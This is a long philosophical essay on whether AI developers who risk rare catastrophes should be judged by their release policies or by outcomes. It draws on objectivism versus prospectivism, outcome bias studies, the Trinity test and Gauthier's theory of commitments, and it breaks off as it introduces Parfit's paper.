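# Judging AI developers for rare catastrophic harms: by their policies or by the outcomes

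## What is being judged when an AI developer takes a risk?

A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Whenever one of them releases a new system, it accepts some chance of seriously harming people outside the company. Most such harm would be modest, but some could be catastrophic. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) use that word for harms such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, though statutes set their own thresholds. They surveyed 272 AI experts, who on average estimated at least a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years for 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk, assuming that companies and governments carried on as before. The experts assigned the most responsibility for dealing with these risks to AI developers and to governments,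 regulators and standards bodies.

We can judge a developer for taking such a risk by how it made the decision or by what happened afterward. The two usually lead to similar judgments, but they can differ greatly when a developer takes every sensible precaution and still causes a disaster, or when it recklessly risks strangers' lives and no one is harmed.

### Policies, outcomes and odds

A *policy* is a rule or plan for how an agent will act across many situations, including ones that may never arise. "Never release a model that can walk a novice through making a pathogen" is a policy, and a company can hold it for years without building such a model. Developers write down some of their policies in safety frameworks, which describe how a company plans to manage risks as its models grow more capable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) counts twelve companies that published or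 updated one in 2025.

*Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) describes how the first version of OpenAI's framework worked. The company tested each model in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomous action. It graded the danger in each area from low to critical, and the worst of the four grades became the model's overall grade. The company's own rules then determined what it could do with a model of that grade, including whether it could release it publicly. But a written framework is only evidence of a policy, because a company that publishes strict rules and waives them whenever a deadline is near has a policy of waiving them.

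An *outcome* is what actually happens: the model goes out and nobody makes a pathogen with it, or somebody does.

Judging an action *ex ante* means judging it by the chances of each outcome as they stood before anyone knew the result. Judging it *ex post* means judging it by what happened and to whom. For example, suppose a heart operation relieves pain and prolongs life but kills 8% of the people who have it. The operation may be a good bet ex ante for a man whose chest pain has forced him to stop working, but it is terrible for him ex post if he is among the 8%.

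The *expected value* of a choice is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A lottery ticket with a one-in-ten chance of paying $100, and otherwise worthless, has an expected value of $10. Häggström similarly calculates that a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people alive amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. He gives that figure serious weight but does not treat it as decisive, because decision theorists still disagree about how to weigh tiny probabilities of enormous losses.

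### Two developers, four cases

Suppose two developers have equally useful products. The careful developer follows a policy that carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe per release, and the careless developer follows one that carries a 1 in 100 chance. Häggström uses the same 1 in 100 chance in a thought experiment about a fatal crash, in which a taxi driver offers to save five minutes by jumping an opening drawbridge with a family in the back seat. Häggström takes it for granted that any sane passenger would refuse. Unlike the driver, the careless developer doesn't ask the people it puts at risk.

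The careful developer's figure is also invented, but it is not far from numbers people use. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) works through a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, for a fictional company, RobotCorp. Its target for harms that involve no human malice is a probability below 1 in 20,000.

Older industries are often stricter. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that the British nuclear regulator regards a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable, and that American aviation rules allow no more than one chance in a billion per flight-hour of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing. The comparison is loose, because a release is not a plant-year and a catastrophe is far more than one death.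 If anything, it suggests that "careful" is a generous word for a developer who accepts a 1 in 10,000 risk per release. If a catastrophe means a million deaths, the careful developer's policy leads to 100 expected deaths per release and the careless developer's to 10,000. Even 1 in 10,000 may not be good enough, but this example assumes that it is defensible and that 1 in 100 is not.

Each developer may be lucky or unlucky, which gives four cases. The last column shows how often each case would occur if each developer made 10,000 releases.

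| Case | Judged by policy | Judged by outcome | Releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful developer, no catastrophe | Acceptable | Acceptable | about 9,999 |
| Careful developer, catastrophe | Acceptable | Unacceptable | about 1 |
| Careless developer, no catastrophe | Unacceptable | Acceptable | about 9,900 |
| Careless developer, catastrophe | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | about 100 |

The two ways of judging agree when the careful developer's release goes well and when the careless developer's release ends in catastrophe. They conflict over the careful developer who causes a catastrophe and the careless developer who doesn't. These conflicts are far from equally common. Of the 9,901 or so releases on which the verdicts differ, all but one belong to a careless developer who got away with it. (The counts treat 10,000 releases as repeatable, which after a real catastrophe they might not be.)

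### Five verdicts that people run together

Someone who says "They should never have released it" may mean that the release was wrong, that it was irrational, that the developer is to blame, that the developer owes compensation, or that nobody should trust the developer again. Any of these can be true without the others.

The easiest distinction to draw is between wrongness and irrationality. An act is wrong if the agent morally ought not to have done it, and other people's claims count heavily in that judgment. It is irrational if it makes no sense given the agent's own aims and beliefs. If the careless developer's owners keep the profits while strangers bear nearly all of the harm, a 1 in 100 gamble may serve the owners' aims very well, and then it is wrong without being irrational. A company that spends its whole budget on a harmless product that nobody wants acts irrationally but not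 wrongly.

People easily confuse deserving blame with owing compensation, because both are often true of the same person. Placani and Broadhead, in *Risk and Responsibility in Context*, draw on the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who distinguished causing a harm from being liable for it, and deserving blame from being morally bound to make amends. The law sometimes requires compensation without fault, as when an employer is liable for harm an employee caused. A careful developer whose release ends in catastrophe might be in a similar position. It caused the harm and perhaps owes compensation, but it is hard to say what it should have done differently.

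*The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) makes a similar distinction for people who build AI hacking tools. If the builders took appropriate care and could not reasonably have foreseen the harm, blaming them would hold them accountable for decisions they made without the knowledge that blame requires. They still helped cause the harm, and they may still have responsibilities that come with their role. This defense only partly helps a careful AI developer, because a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe is foreseen even though it is small.

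Deciding whether to trust a developer involves predicting how it will handle its next release. If a careless developer happens to cause no harm, there is no victim to compensate, but it would still be odd to give that developer a more powerful system because of its clean record. In *Mental states*, Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues (2026) review the psychology of moral judgment and say that people judge character to predict how someone will behave in other situations. These judgments can differ from judgments of the act. In one experiment they cite, people thought worse of a chief executive who asked for a marble table engraved with the executive's own likeness than of one who asked for a cash bonus, though they considered neither request wrong.

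There is some evidence that people already give outcomes more weight in some verdicts than in others. *Crime and punishment* (Cushman, 2008) starts with two drunk drivers, Hal and Peter, who both lose control on an icy road. Hal hits a tree and can expect a $250 fine in Massachusetts. Peter hits a girl and faces at least two and a half years in prison for vehicular manslaughter.

Cushman then gave volunteers short stories that separately varied whether the agent believed the act would cause harm, whether the agent wanted harm, and whether harm occurred. In one story, a sculpture student welds a piece of metal that her partner is holding. Some volunteers rated how wrong the behavior was, and others rated how much blame the agent deserved. Whether harm occurred explained 3% of the variation in the wrongness ratings and 22% in the blame ratings. The agent's belief explained the most variation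 in both, 62% for wrongness and 50% for blame.

Luck affects ordinary judgments of blame more than judgments of wrongness, but people can't always keep it out of a verdict when they try. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) gave 20 undergraduates the heart operation described above and asked them to rate the physician's decision to go ahead from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct), based on the quality of the thinking. The students knew the 8% death rate, so the result of the operation gave them no further information about the decision. They still rated it 0.85 on average when the patient lived and −0.05 when he died. Across all the matched pairs of medical cases in that experiment, students gave the two versions equal ratings 46% of the time.

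Both experiments show how people judge decisions but don't establish how people should judge them, and a burned hand or one dead patient is a much smaller harm than a million deaths. Still, the experiments are a reason to be suspicious when someone says after a disaster that the decision was plainly bad.

The right balance between policy and outcome may also depend on the kind of judgment being made. Decisions about compensation can hardly leave out the outcome, because without a harm there is nothing to compensate. Trust seems to depend on the policy, and the outcome is at most evidence about that policy. It is harder to say how far wrongness, irrationality and blame depend on each, and philosophers disagree about all three.

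### Why rare catastrophes make the conflict sharp

For everyday risks, judging by policy and judging by outcomes tend to lead to the same verdict over time. A delivery firm with reckless drivers will have crashes within months, its insurer will notice, and its record will soon be about as bad as its policy.

A rare catastrophe allows no such correction. The careless developer has a 99% chance of getting through any one release without a catastrophe. If the releases are independent, it has an 82% chance of getting through 20 of them, and it must make 69 before a catastrophe becomes more likely than not. The careful developer reaches that point after nearly 7,000. Häggström makes a similar calculation for the whole industry. If every new model from every company carried a 2% chance of ending humanity, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after a few dozen releases, though every company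 would have a perfect record until the catastrophe happened.

People do mistake such records for safety. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official report on the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger, the physicist Richard Feynman found that NASA officials often accepted a known risk because earlier flights had taken the same risk and returned safely. He compared this to Russian roulette, where surviving the first shot is little comfort for the next.

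The delivery firm can pay its victims, retrain its drivers and carry on under closer watch, but an AI developer may be unable to repair a catastrophe. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's framework, which counts an outcome as catastrophic only if its harmful effects would be large in scale, devastating and potentially irreversible. One source of irreversibility is the release of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that developers cannot recall these models after release. Another source is loss of control, where nobody controls what an AI system does. ASIS, an association of security professionals, notes in its summary of the same report that regaining control could be expensive or even impossible. Not every catastrophe would be irreversible, and somebody could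 in principle compensate for a $100 billion loss. But no payment restores a million lives, and learning only after such deaths which developer did not deserve trust would be of little use.

All this supports judging developers by their policies. But judging a policy before the outcome is known requires some idea of the odds, and nobody knows the odds. Placani and Broadhead explain the economist Frank Knight's distinction between *risk*, where the probabilities are known, and *uncertainty*, where they are not. The two developers in the example face risk because the example includes the probabilities, while real developers face uncertainty.

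AI developers are not the first to take a risk with everything at stake. Häggström recalls that before the first nuclear test in 1945, physicists on the project studied whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They concluded that this was very unlikely but that further work on the subject was highly desirable, and the project went ahead with the test. Physicists now know that the atmosphere could not have ignited, but the people in charge in 1945 made their decision without knowing that.

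There is even less evidence for AI. Ziosi and colleagues note that historical data on rare and severe harms are sparse or absent, and that developers mostly set their thresholds by what a model can do, without stating how likely harm is. A company's policy may therefore not contain a figure like 1 in 10,000. *Dark Speculation* (2025) adds that some possible harms are hard to assign a probability because nobody has thought of them yet.

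Expert opinion is a poor substitute for real frequencies. Saeri and colleagues warn that their survey figures summarize expert beliefs and are not calibrated to how often harms actually occur. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that AI models' answers cluster around 10%, while human experts do not converge on any figure. The models' agreement is probably weak evidence because they likely share much of their training text.

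Estimates of risk can differ widely even for a machine with a flight history, such as the Space Shuttle. Feynman found that estimates of the chance of losing the vehicle and its crew ranged from roughly 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among management. That is a 1,000-fold range, while the careful and careless developers differ by a factor of only 100. With estimates as loose as NASA's, an outsider could not tell the two developers apart, and the careless developer's managers might sincerely believe they were running the careful one.

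## Does the outcome decide whether taking the risk was wrong?

Suppose the careless developer's managers believe that their next release carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe, but their own test results, properly analyzed, support a figure of 1 in 100. Suppose also that nothing anyone will ever do with the model could in fact cause a catastrophe. Whether releasing it is wrong could depend on the managers' belief, the evidence or the facts, and moral philosophers have defended all three views.

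### The facts, the evidence or the belief

*Objectivism* is the view that what an agent ought to do depends on all the facts, known or not. Graham gives it a qualified defense in *Subjective versus Objective Moral Wrongness*. In one of his examples, Chen is about to flip a light switch so that Gomez can look for her wallet. All of Chen's evidence indicates that the switch will only turn on the light, but somebody has wired it to a bomb that will kill twenty people. Objectivists hold that flipping the switch is wrong, because it is wrong to kill innocent people when one can avoid it, though Chen would not be to blame. They think blameless wrongdoing is common, and Graham's everyday example is someone who takes another person's identical jacket from a cloakroom by mistake.

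*Prospectivism* is the view that what an agent ought to do depends on the evidence available when acting. Zimmerman (2007), in *On the Fulfillment of Moral Obligation*, defends it with the example of a borrower who has promised to return a book by Friday. W. D. Ross, an objectivist when he discussed the example in 1930, accepted that a borrower who packs the book carelessly does their duty if it happens to arrive, and that one who packs it carefully fails in their duty if it doesn't. He called this consequence curious. Zimmerman thinks the borrower's duty is to do whatever gives the best prospect of returning the book on time, so the careful packer has done their duty even if the book doesn't arrive.

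By 1939, Ross had changed his mind under the influence of H. A. Prichard and held that duty depends on what the agent believes. Few philosophers now defend this view, called *subjectivism*, but Spelman (2017) does in *Moral Obligation, Evidence, and Belief*. Zimmerman objects that subjectivism would make any act right, however vile, if the agent thought it the most suitable thing to do, and would make it pointless to investigate what one ought to do. Spelman accepts that if Hitler believed mass murder was best, then ordering it was permissible for him, though it could still fall far short of what was morally best.

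Under subjectivism, the managers in the example would do nothing wrong by releasing their model, and a company could reduce its wrongdoing by convincing itself that its products were safe.

### Jackson's drug case

*Objectivism and Prospectivism About Rightness* (Mason, 2013) explains that much of the recent debate concerns a case Frank Jackson published in 1991, which resembles an earlier one by Donald Regan. A doctor, Jill, is treating John for a minor but not trivial skin complaint. One drug will relieve the complaint without completely curing it. Of two other drugs, one will cure John completely and the other will kill him, and Jill cannot tell which is which. *Moral Decision Guides* (Smith, 2022) gives the case with numbers. The two possibilities in the middle columns are equally likely.

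| Treatment | Value if drug X is the cure | Value if drug Y is the cure | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe drug | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Drug X | 50 | −100 | −25 |
| Drug Y | −100 | 50 | −25 |
| No treatment | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Nearly everyone agrees that Jill ought to prescribe the safe drug. But she knows that either X or Y would do John more good. So if she ought to do whatever is in fact best, prescribing the safe drug is certain to be wrong.

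Objectivists already had an answer to simpler cases, such as one from Ross that Zimmerman discusses, in which a driver pulls out of a side road without slowing down and the main road happens to be clear. G. E. Moore, an early objectivist, would say that the driver may well deserve blame but has not done wrong. That answer doesn't help with Jill. The driver can't be sure that the road is clear, so a driver who wants to avoid doing wrong has a reason to slow down. But Jill is sure that the safe drug is not the best one, so if objectivism were true and she cared only about avoiding wrongdoing, she would have to rule out that drug and risk John's life to cure a rash.

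A release decision can have a similar structure. Suppose the careless developer could release its model with restrictions that make it safe but slightly less useful. Releasing it without restrictions has a 99% chance of turning out better. A developer that aimed to do whatever was most likely to be objectively right would therefore drop the restrictions, even though the expected number of deaths from doing so is 10,000.

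Some objectivists accept the verdict on Jill. Mason cites Fred Feldman, who says of a similar case that the right treatment is whichever one would actually be best. Graham's reply is more appealing. He argues that wrongs differ in seriousness and that a conscientious person cares about how serious a wrong is, as well as whether an act is wrong. Killing a patient, for example, is a far more serious wrong than undertreating a rash. Thomas Hurka describes the resulting aim as minimizing the expected serious wrongness of one's actions.

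We can illustrate this with Smith's numbers if we measure how serious a wrong is by how far the act falls short of the best one available. The safe drug is certain to fall short by 10. Drugs X and Y each fall short by either 0 or 150, for an average of 75. Jill should therefore prescribe the safe drug, even though doing so is certain to be slightly wrong. On this measure, the rule always favors the option with the highest expected value, because an option's expected shortfall is a fixed number (here 50) minus its expected value.

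An objectivist and a prospectivist can therefore give Jill the same advice and disagree only about what kind of advice it is. Smith objects that objectivism has no implications of its own about risk, so the advice must come from somewhere else. Graham agrees, and says it comes from the theory of rational choice, but he sees no reason why morality can't be combined with that theory. Someone who believes that only pleasure makes a life go well can similarly combine that belief with a sensible way of handling uncertainty, even though they can't be sure which choice will bring the most pleasure.

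Smith has another objection that is harder to answer. In Graham's earlier work, "Jill ought to prescribe the safe drug" means that doing so best serves Jill's goals, and the devil could use the same "ought" in choosing a plague over an earthquake because the plague would cause more pain. But Jill ought to prescribe the safe drug even if she doesn't care about John at all. Graham later revised his account to refer to the goals that Jill ideally ought to have. Smith replies that those are moral goals, so the "ought" is moral after all. This matters for AI developers because a developer that is indifferent to strangers may rationally gamble with their lives. If caution were required only by a developer's own goals, the requirement would not apply to the developer that most needs it.

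Jackson's argument against objectivism might also work against prospectivism. Spelman imagines a doctor, Harry, who believes that his best bet is to do nothing. A senior colleague tells him that his evidence doesn't justify this belief, but an emergency calls her away before she can explain what it does justify. If Harry tried to do what his evidence supports, he would have to guess between two drugs, which would be reckless. Spelman concludes that Harry ought to follow his belief, and that the reasons for giving up objectivism are also reasons for giving up prospectivism. Mason accepts that a similar case by Smith works against her own view, just as Jackson's does against objectivism. She responds that people who can't work out what is reasonable need a separate, subjective "ought".

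If an auditor found serious errors in an AI developer's risk estimate but couldn't supply a better one, the developer would be in much the same position as Harry. But the auditor's warning is also evidence, so a prospectivist can say that the developer's evidence now supports caution, and that the developer need not rely on a belief it knows is unjustified.

### When the careful developer causes a catastrophe

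For an objectivist, the careful developer's disastrous release was wrong because it killed a million people who would have lived if the developer had withheld the model. The developer may be blameless, as Chen is, but unlike Chen, who had no reason to suspect a bomb, the developer foresaw the risk.

A prospectivist judges the release by the evidence the developer had the day before. The release was permissible if no alternative offered a better prospect. If another month of testing would have halved the 100 expected deaths with little downside, the release was wrong, and would have been just as wrong if nobody had died. The catastrophe can also raise doubts about the estimate itself. Bronfman argues in *Rationality in Hindsight* that the failure of a prediction is often some evidence that it was unreasonable to begin with.

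Many people will want to say that the release was both right and wrong. Smith, in *Subjective Rightness*, describes a security guard who believes, after a plane hits a skyscraper, that the elevators will stop working, so he sends the office workers down the stairs. This takes too long, and they all die. Smith observes that such cases pull people toward both verdicts, and she responds by distinguishing an objective "ought" from a subjective one. Zimmerman thinks this doesn't help, because a person deciding what to do is asking a single question and still needs to know which "ought" to follow.

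Mason is more willing to use "should" in several senses. If Jill later learned that a patient's blood type determines which drug works, she could naturally say she should have prescribed that drug, because she wants to do better next time. Spelman points out that Jill still wouldn't say she had violated a moral obligation. The careful developer's engineers could likewise say "we should have held it back" without admitting wrongdoing.

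The prospectivist verdict is much easier to accept when the result is a lingering rash than when it is a million deaths. But Baron and Hershey's students rated the same operation worse when the patient died, even though they were supposed to be rating the decision. Discomfort with the prospectivist verdict may partly come from the same bias.

### When the careless developer harms nobody

An objectivist can blame the careless developer for taking the risk but can't easily call its lucky release wrong, since the product was useful and hurt nobody. If the right act is the one with the best results, as Moore thought, delaying this release for more safety tests would even have been wrong, because customers would have waited longer for a model that was already harmless.

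Prospectivists think the lucky release was as wrong as an unlucky one would have been. That seems the better view, but it isn't obvious whom the developer has wronged. Zimmerman gives the example of a doctor driving to a patient. The doctor knows that one route takes 30 minutes. Of two other routes, one takes 25 minutes and the other two hours, but the doctor doesn't know which is which. The doctor tosses a coin to choose between those two, happens to pick the faster one, and arrives five minutes sooner than the 30-minute route would have taken. Zimmerman thinks the patient could still reasonably be furious, because the doctor infringed the patient's right not to be put at such a risk.

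Not everyone thinks that people have such rights. Zimmerman quotes the philosopher Montague, who argues that someone who makes it probable that she will reveal the contents of your diary violates no right of yours unless she actually reveals them. Graham lists Judith Jarvis Thomson, who wrote extensively about rights and risk, among the objectivists. An objectivist would naturally hold that people have claims against being harmed, and that a risk matters because of the harm it may lead to. This position keeps rights simple, but it implies that the patient can complain only about the doctor's character.

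Imposing a risk on people may itself harm them. Finkelstein (2003), in *Is risk a harm?*, begins with a driver speeding down a street where children are playing, a doctor operating under the influence of alcohol and a pilot flying without enough sleep, and asks how we should think about them if the feared accident never happens. Rowe, in *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?*, names Finkelstein among several writers who hold that imposing a risk of harm can itself harm someone. This would directly explain why the careless developer did wrong, since it would have harmed everyone it put at risk, even if they never found out.

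It is difficult to explain how a risk leaves anyone worse off. In Rowe's example, a drunk driver, Beth, narrowly misses a pedestrian, Adam, who never notices her and is neither hurt nor frightened. Whether the risk harmed him may depend on what a probability is, and Placani and Broadhead describe two main interpretations. On the subjective interpretation, a probability is someone's degree of belief, and it is hard to see how someone else's belief could make Adam worse off. Rowe argues that subjective risks do not harm.

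On the frequency interpretation, the probability of harm is the proportion of cases in some class that end badly, such as the proportion of pedestrians hit by drunk drivers on similar roads. That proportion describes the class, and Adam belongs to many classes with different proportions. *Risk, Death and Harm* (Adler, 2003) argues that imposing a risk in this sense should be neither a crime nor a ground for a lawsuit, at least if crimes and lawsuits both require harm.

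The legal philosopher John Oberdiek suggests that imposing a risk on people wrongs them by reducing their autonomy, because it takes away safe options. A review of his work in Jotwell, an online law journal, explains that he has to account for risk apart from any injury or distress it causes. If someone buries a land mine on one of the three paths to your house, you have only two safe paths left, which is a loss even if you never use the third or hear about the mine. The idea fits AI unusually well because a model that might kill people anywhere could leave nobody with a safe place to go, whereas a pedestrian can avoid a street full of drunk drivers.

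But if the mine was a dud, the third path was safe all along, and it is unclear what you lost. The same problem arises when a careless developer's model turns out to be harmless. Oberdiek's account also has to explain why most driving isn't wrong, even though every car on the road makes some options slightly less safe. Losing a safe option can therefore be at most a reason against imposing a risk, and the benefits may outweigh it.

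Zimmerman's view avoids these problems because an act can infringe a right without leaving anyone worse off. The doctor's patient arguably benefited from the coin toss but still had a right that the doctor not toss the coin. Similarly, the careless developer can wrong millions of people without harming any of them.

Zimmerman accepts an awkward consequence of this solution. If a borrower returns the book by the delivery service that the evidence favors and the service loses it, the borrower has respected the lender's right, even though the lender never gets the book back. By the same reasoning, a careful developer that chose the option with the best prospects has respected the rights of everyone its model later kills. The bereaved families would find that hard to accept, and they might still have a claim to compensation.

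### The Trinity test

The first nuclear test, Trinity, came closer than most historical decisions to a lucky gamble with everyone's life. Häggström quotes the physicists' report on whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. The physicists wanted further work because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory basis in experiments. The report is dated 1946, after the test, so it is only an approximate guide to what they knew on the day.

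For an objectivist, the danger of igniting the atmosphere could not have made the test wrong, because there was no such danger. The test might have been wrong for other reasons, such as radioactive fallout or the use of the bomb against cities. But objectivists have to treat the worry about ignition as mistaken, though it might affect how much blame the physicists deserved.

A prospectivist has to ask what the evidence supported in 1945. About 2.3 billion people were alive, so even a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone would have meant 2,300 expected deaths. The answer also depends on how well we expect people to reason from their evidence. A perfect reasoner might have coped with the complexity of the argument but would still have lacked the missing experiments. Mason prefers the standard of a reasonable person who is good enough at estimating probabilities, and by that standard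 some doubt was probably justified.

Zimmerman adds that people can be obliged to improve their evidence. In his driving example, the doctor might have had a duty to find out earlier which route was slow. If the physicists made a mistake, perhaps it was going ahead before doing the further work recommended in the report. Whether that was a mistake depends on how long the work would have taken and how much harm a delay would have done during a war.

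Subjectivists would look only at what the people in charge believed. On this view, going ahead was permissible if those people believed it was best, even if their calculations were bad.

The test is also a difficult case for the view that risk is a harm. If ignition was physically impossible, it would never happen in any number of identical tests. The risk then lay only in the physicists' incomplete knowledge, which made a farmer on another continent no less safe. One could still argue that they wronged the farmer by going ahead without better evidence.

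Häggström sees a parallel in OpenAI's release of its model GPT-4 in 2023. In its technical report, OpenAI concluded that the model probably couldn't yet copy itself and gather resources without human help, but that understanding the risk fully would take more research. It released the model anyway, and no catastrophe followed. An objectivist can treat the release much like the Trinity test, since GPT-4 turned out to be far too weak to take over anything. A prospectivist would want to know how much doubt "probably" covered. They would also ask what would have been lost by doing more of the research first, since OpenAI was hurrying to launch a product and didn't have the physicists' wartime reason to hurry.

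## Is it rational to carry out a policy after luck has turned against it?

Once the Trinity bomb had exploded, the physicists had nothing left to decide about that test, but other gambles leave a second decision. Some policies require a sacrifice only if things go badly. For example, a company might pledge to withhold any model that proves too dangerous, and then find that its newest model is. The pledge may have been a good bet when the company made it, but the company must now decide whether to keep it, knowing that the bet turned out badly.

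The philosophers who have worked hardest on this problem ask what is rational for an agent with given aims, and mostly leave morality aside. Their examples are promises and threats, which often work only if others believe the agent will follow through.

### The farmer's promise

Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, adapts a story from David Hume. A farmer's crops will be ready in one week and a neighbor's in two, and both would do better harvesting together than alone. The farmer is about to sell the farm and retire to Florida, doesn't care about the neighbor and is a poor liar. Once the neighbor has helped, helping in return would take work and gain the farmer nothing. A farmer who always does whatever is best from that moment on would therefore not help. The neighbor can predict this and won't help either, so both harvest alone. Gauthier thinks something must be wrong with an idea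 of rationality that leaves rational people worse off by their own standards than they needed to be.

He then adds luck to the story. The farmer doesn't learn whether returning the neighbor's help will be easy or ruinous until after he has received it. The numbers measure how well each person's life goes.

| What happens | Farmer | Neighbor |
|---|---|---|
| Each harvests alone | 5 | 9 |
| Both help, and the farmer is lucky (80% chance) | 8 | 10 |
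| Both help, and the farmer is unlucky (20% chance) | 0 | 10 |
| The neighbor helps and the farmer doesn't | 10 | 0 |

A farmer who promises to help and always keeps the promise has an 80% chance of getting 8 and a 20% chance of getting 0, for an expected value of 6.4. Without the promise, the farmer harvests alone and gets 5, so promising has the higher expected value. If the farmer promises, the neighbor helps, and the farmer is then unlucky, keeping the promise leaves the farmer with 0. Breaking it would bring 10, and never having made it would have brought 5.

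The farmer can get help only by promising to return it even if luck is bad. A promise to return it only if luck is good would be worth 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 10 = 8.4 to the farmer, but only 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8 to the neighbor, who can get 9 by refusing. With these payoffs, the neighbor would accept the limited promise only if the chance of good luck were above 90%.

### Gauthier's change of mind

Gauthier used to think that the unlucky farmer should keep the promise. On the account he published in 1984, as MacIntosh summarizes it in *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*, it is rational to form an intention if forming it has the highest expected value, and rational to carry it out if it was rational to form it. The farmer should therefore help, because 6.4 was more than 5 in the original calculation.

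On Gauthier's earlier view, the farmer may drop the promise if the situation is very different from the one the farmer had in mind, or if the reasons for making it were bad even then. Neither is true here, because the farmer's calculation included the 20% chance of bad luck from the start, so the bad luck doesn't release the farmer from the promise.

By 1994 Gauthier had given this up. He argued that when a threat fails, the person who made it learns that making it wasn't the best thing to do, although they had believed it was. Carrying out the threat anyway would mean ignoring that knowledge, and he couldn't see how ignoring it would serve the person's aims.

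Gauthier replaced the old account with a test that the agent applies when the time comes to act. Keeping a promise is rational if the agent expects to end up better off by keeping it than by never having made any promise. A promise that fails this test is "foolish", and the agent should then do whatever is best from that point on. A promise can pass the test even if a smaller one would have been enough. If you offer $100 for something the seller would have sold for $50, your offer isn't foolish as long as the thing is worth $100 to you.

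The test can also require an act that does the agent no good when the time comes. In Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, a rich scholar who is good at reading intentions will pay you a million dollars tonight if you sincerely intend to drink a toxin tomorrow morning. The toxin would make you ill for a day but do no lasting harm, and you get the money whether or not you drink it. Gauthier thinks you should still drink, because a million dollars and a day's illness are better than neither. Kavka thinks drinking would be irrational, since by morning it can only make you ill.

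By the same reasoning, the lucky farmer should keep the promise, since 8 is more than 5, even though breaking it would bring 10. The unlucky farmer should break it, since 0 is less than 5. But a farmer who knows this in advance can sincerely offer only the limited promise, which the neighbor will refuse. Both then harvest alone, and the farmer misses out on a bet worth 1.4 more.

Gauthier's reason for changing his mind is not entirely convincing. "The best thing to do" can mean what will turn out best or what has the best prospects. Bad luck shows that the promise didn't turn out best, but the farmer never believed that it was certain to. The farmer believed that it had the best prospects, and at the time it did. Similarly, Jill, the doctor in Jackson's drug case, made no mistake in prescribing the safe drug, even if she later learns which of the others would have cured her patient. Gauthier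 could answer that the agent has to act now, with everything known now, and that past prospects are no longer a reason to do anything. But that answer would also seem to count against drinking the toxin.

MacIntosh compares the two accounts by the risks they involve. Under the earlier account, people can make any commitment that is a good enough bet, but they occasionally have to do something disastrous. People who follow the later one avoid those disasters but have to give up some very good bets. They choose commitments as if they were trying to make their worst possible outcome as mild as possible. MacIntosh points out that this is not always safer, because someone whose only protection against an attack is a sincere threat to retaliate may face near-certain attack if they can't make the threat.

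### Policies and apocalyptic threats

Ordinary threats fare even worse than risky promises on Gauthier's later test. Suppose two farmers share a lane, and one threatens to stop maintaining it if the other stops contributing. Both would suffer if the lane fell apart. If the threat fails, a farmer who carries it out ends up worse off than if they had said nothing. A rational person would therefore not carry it out and could not sincerely make it.

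Gauthier defends carrying out some threats and risky promises as rational by treating them as parts of a policy. A company might have a policy of retaliating whenever a competitor cuts its prices. Retaliating in one case may cost more than it brings in, even counting the effect on the company's reputation. But the company should compare its position with what it would have been without the policy, instead of without this one threat. If the policy has gained, or can be expected to gain, more than the retaliation costs, retaliating is rational.

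If the farmer stays and makes the same promise to a different neighbor at each of ten harvests, eight lucky harvests and two unlucky ones would bring 64, compared with 50 for harvesting alone every time. If the first harvest is unlucky, the farmer can still expect 57.6 from the other nine, and so has a reason to keep the first promise.

A policy can survive ordinary bad luck, but a long enough run of it brings the original problem back. With six or fewer lucky harvests out of ten, the policy brings at most 48, which is worse than having no policy. The chance of that is about 12%. If a farmer is heading for such a result when the last promise falls due, then on Gauthier's account the farmer has no reason to keep that promise if it turns out unlucky. The last neighbor, knowing the farmer's record, would refuse to help.

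Finkelstein (2013), in *Pragmatic Rationality and Risk*, argues that theories like Gauthier's, which judge a plan by whether the agent fares better for having it, have trouble justifying any plan that involves risk. Finkelstein considers whether they could solve this problem by treating a chance of a benefit as a benefit in itself. The unlucky farmer would then have received something for the promise, an 80% chance of a good result. This mirrors the idea that a risk of harm is itself a harm, and it has a similar weakness, because it is hard to see what the chance is still worth to a farmer who knows that nothing came of it.

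Gauthier also sets a limit on what a policy can justify. An *apocalyptic threat* is one that, if it failed, would require its maker to bring utter disaster on themselves. Suppose a policy of ordinary threats will gain someone 100 over a lifetime. One apocalyptic threat would gain another 50, with a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing and causing a loss of 100,000. The expected loss from failure is only 10, so adding the threat raises the expected value of the policy by about 40.

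On Gauthier's earlier account, this person should make the threat and, if it fails, carry it out. On his later account, they should do neither, because if the threat failed, they would face a loss far greater than everything the policy had gained or could still gain, and would do better to back down. Knowing this, they can't sincerely make the threat. A low probability of failure makes no difference, because they apply the test after the failure.

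Gauthier admits that, under this limit, a rational person might be unable to make a sincere apocalyptic threat even when nothing else would save them from serious misfortune. He had set out to avoid this kind of result. He concludes that no account of reasons can guarantee that acting on them will look best from every point in an agent's life, since what the agent can reasonably expect changes over time.

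### Parfit's coconut

Parfit's *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* rejects the idea that a good commitment makes the acts it leads to rational. He finished the paper in 1994 in reply to other work by Gauthier, and it doesn't discuss *Assure and Threaten*. But it distinguishes three versions of the idea, and all three apply to the farmer too.

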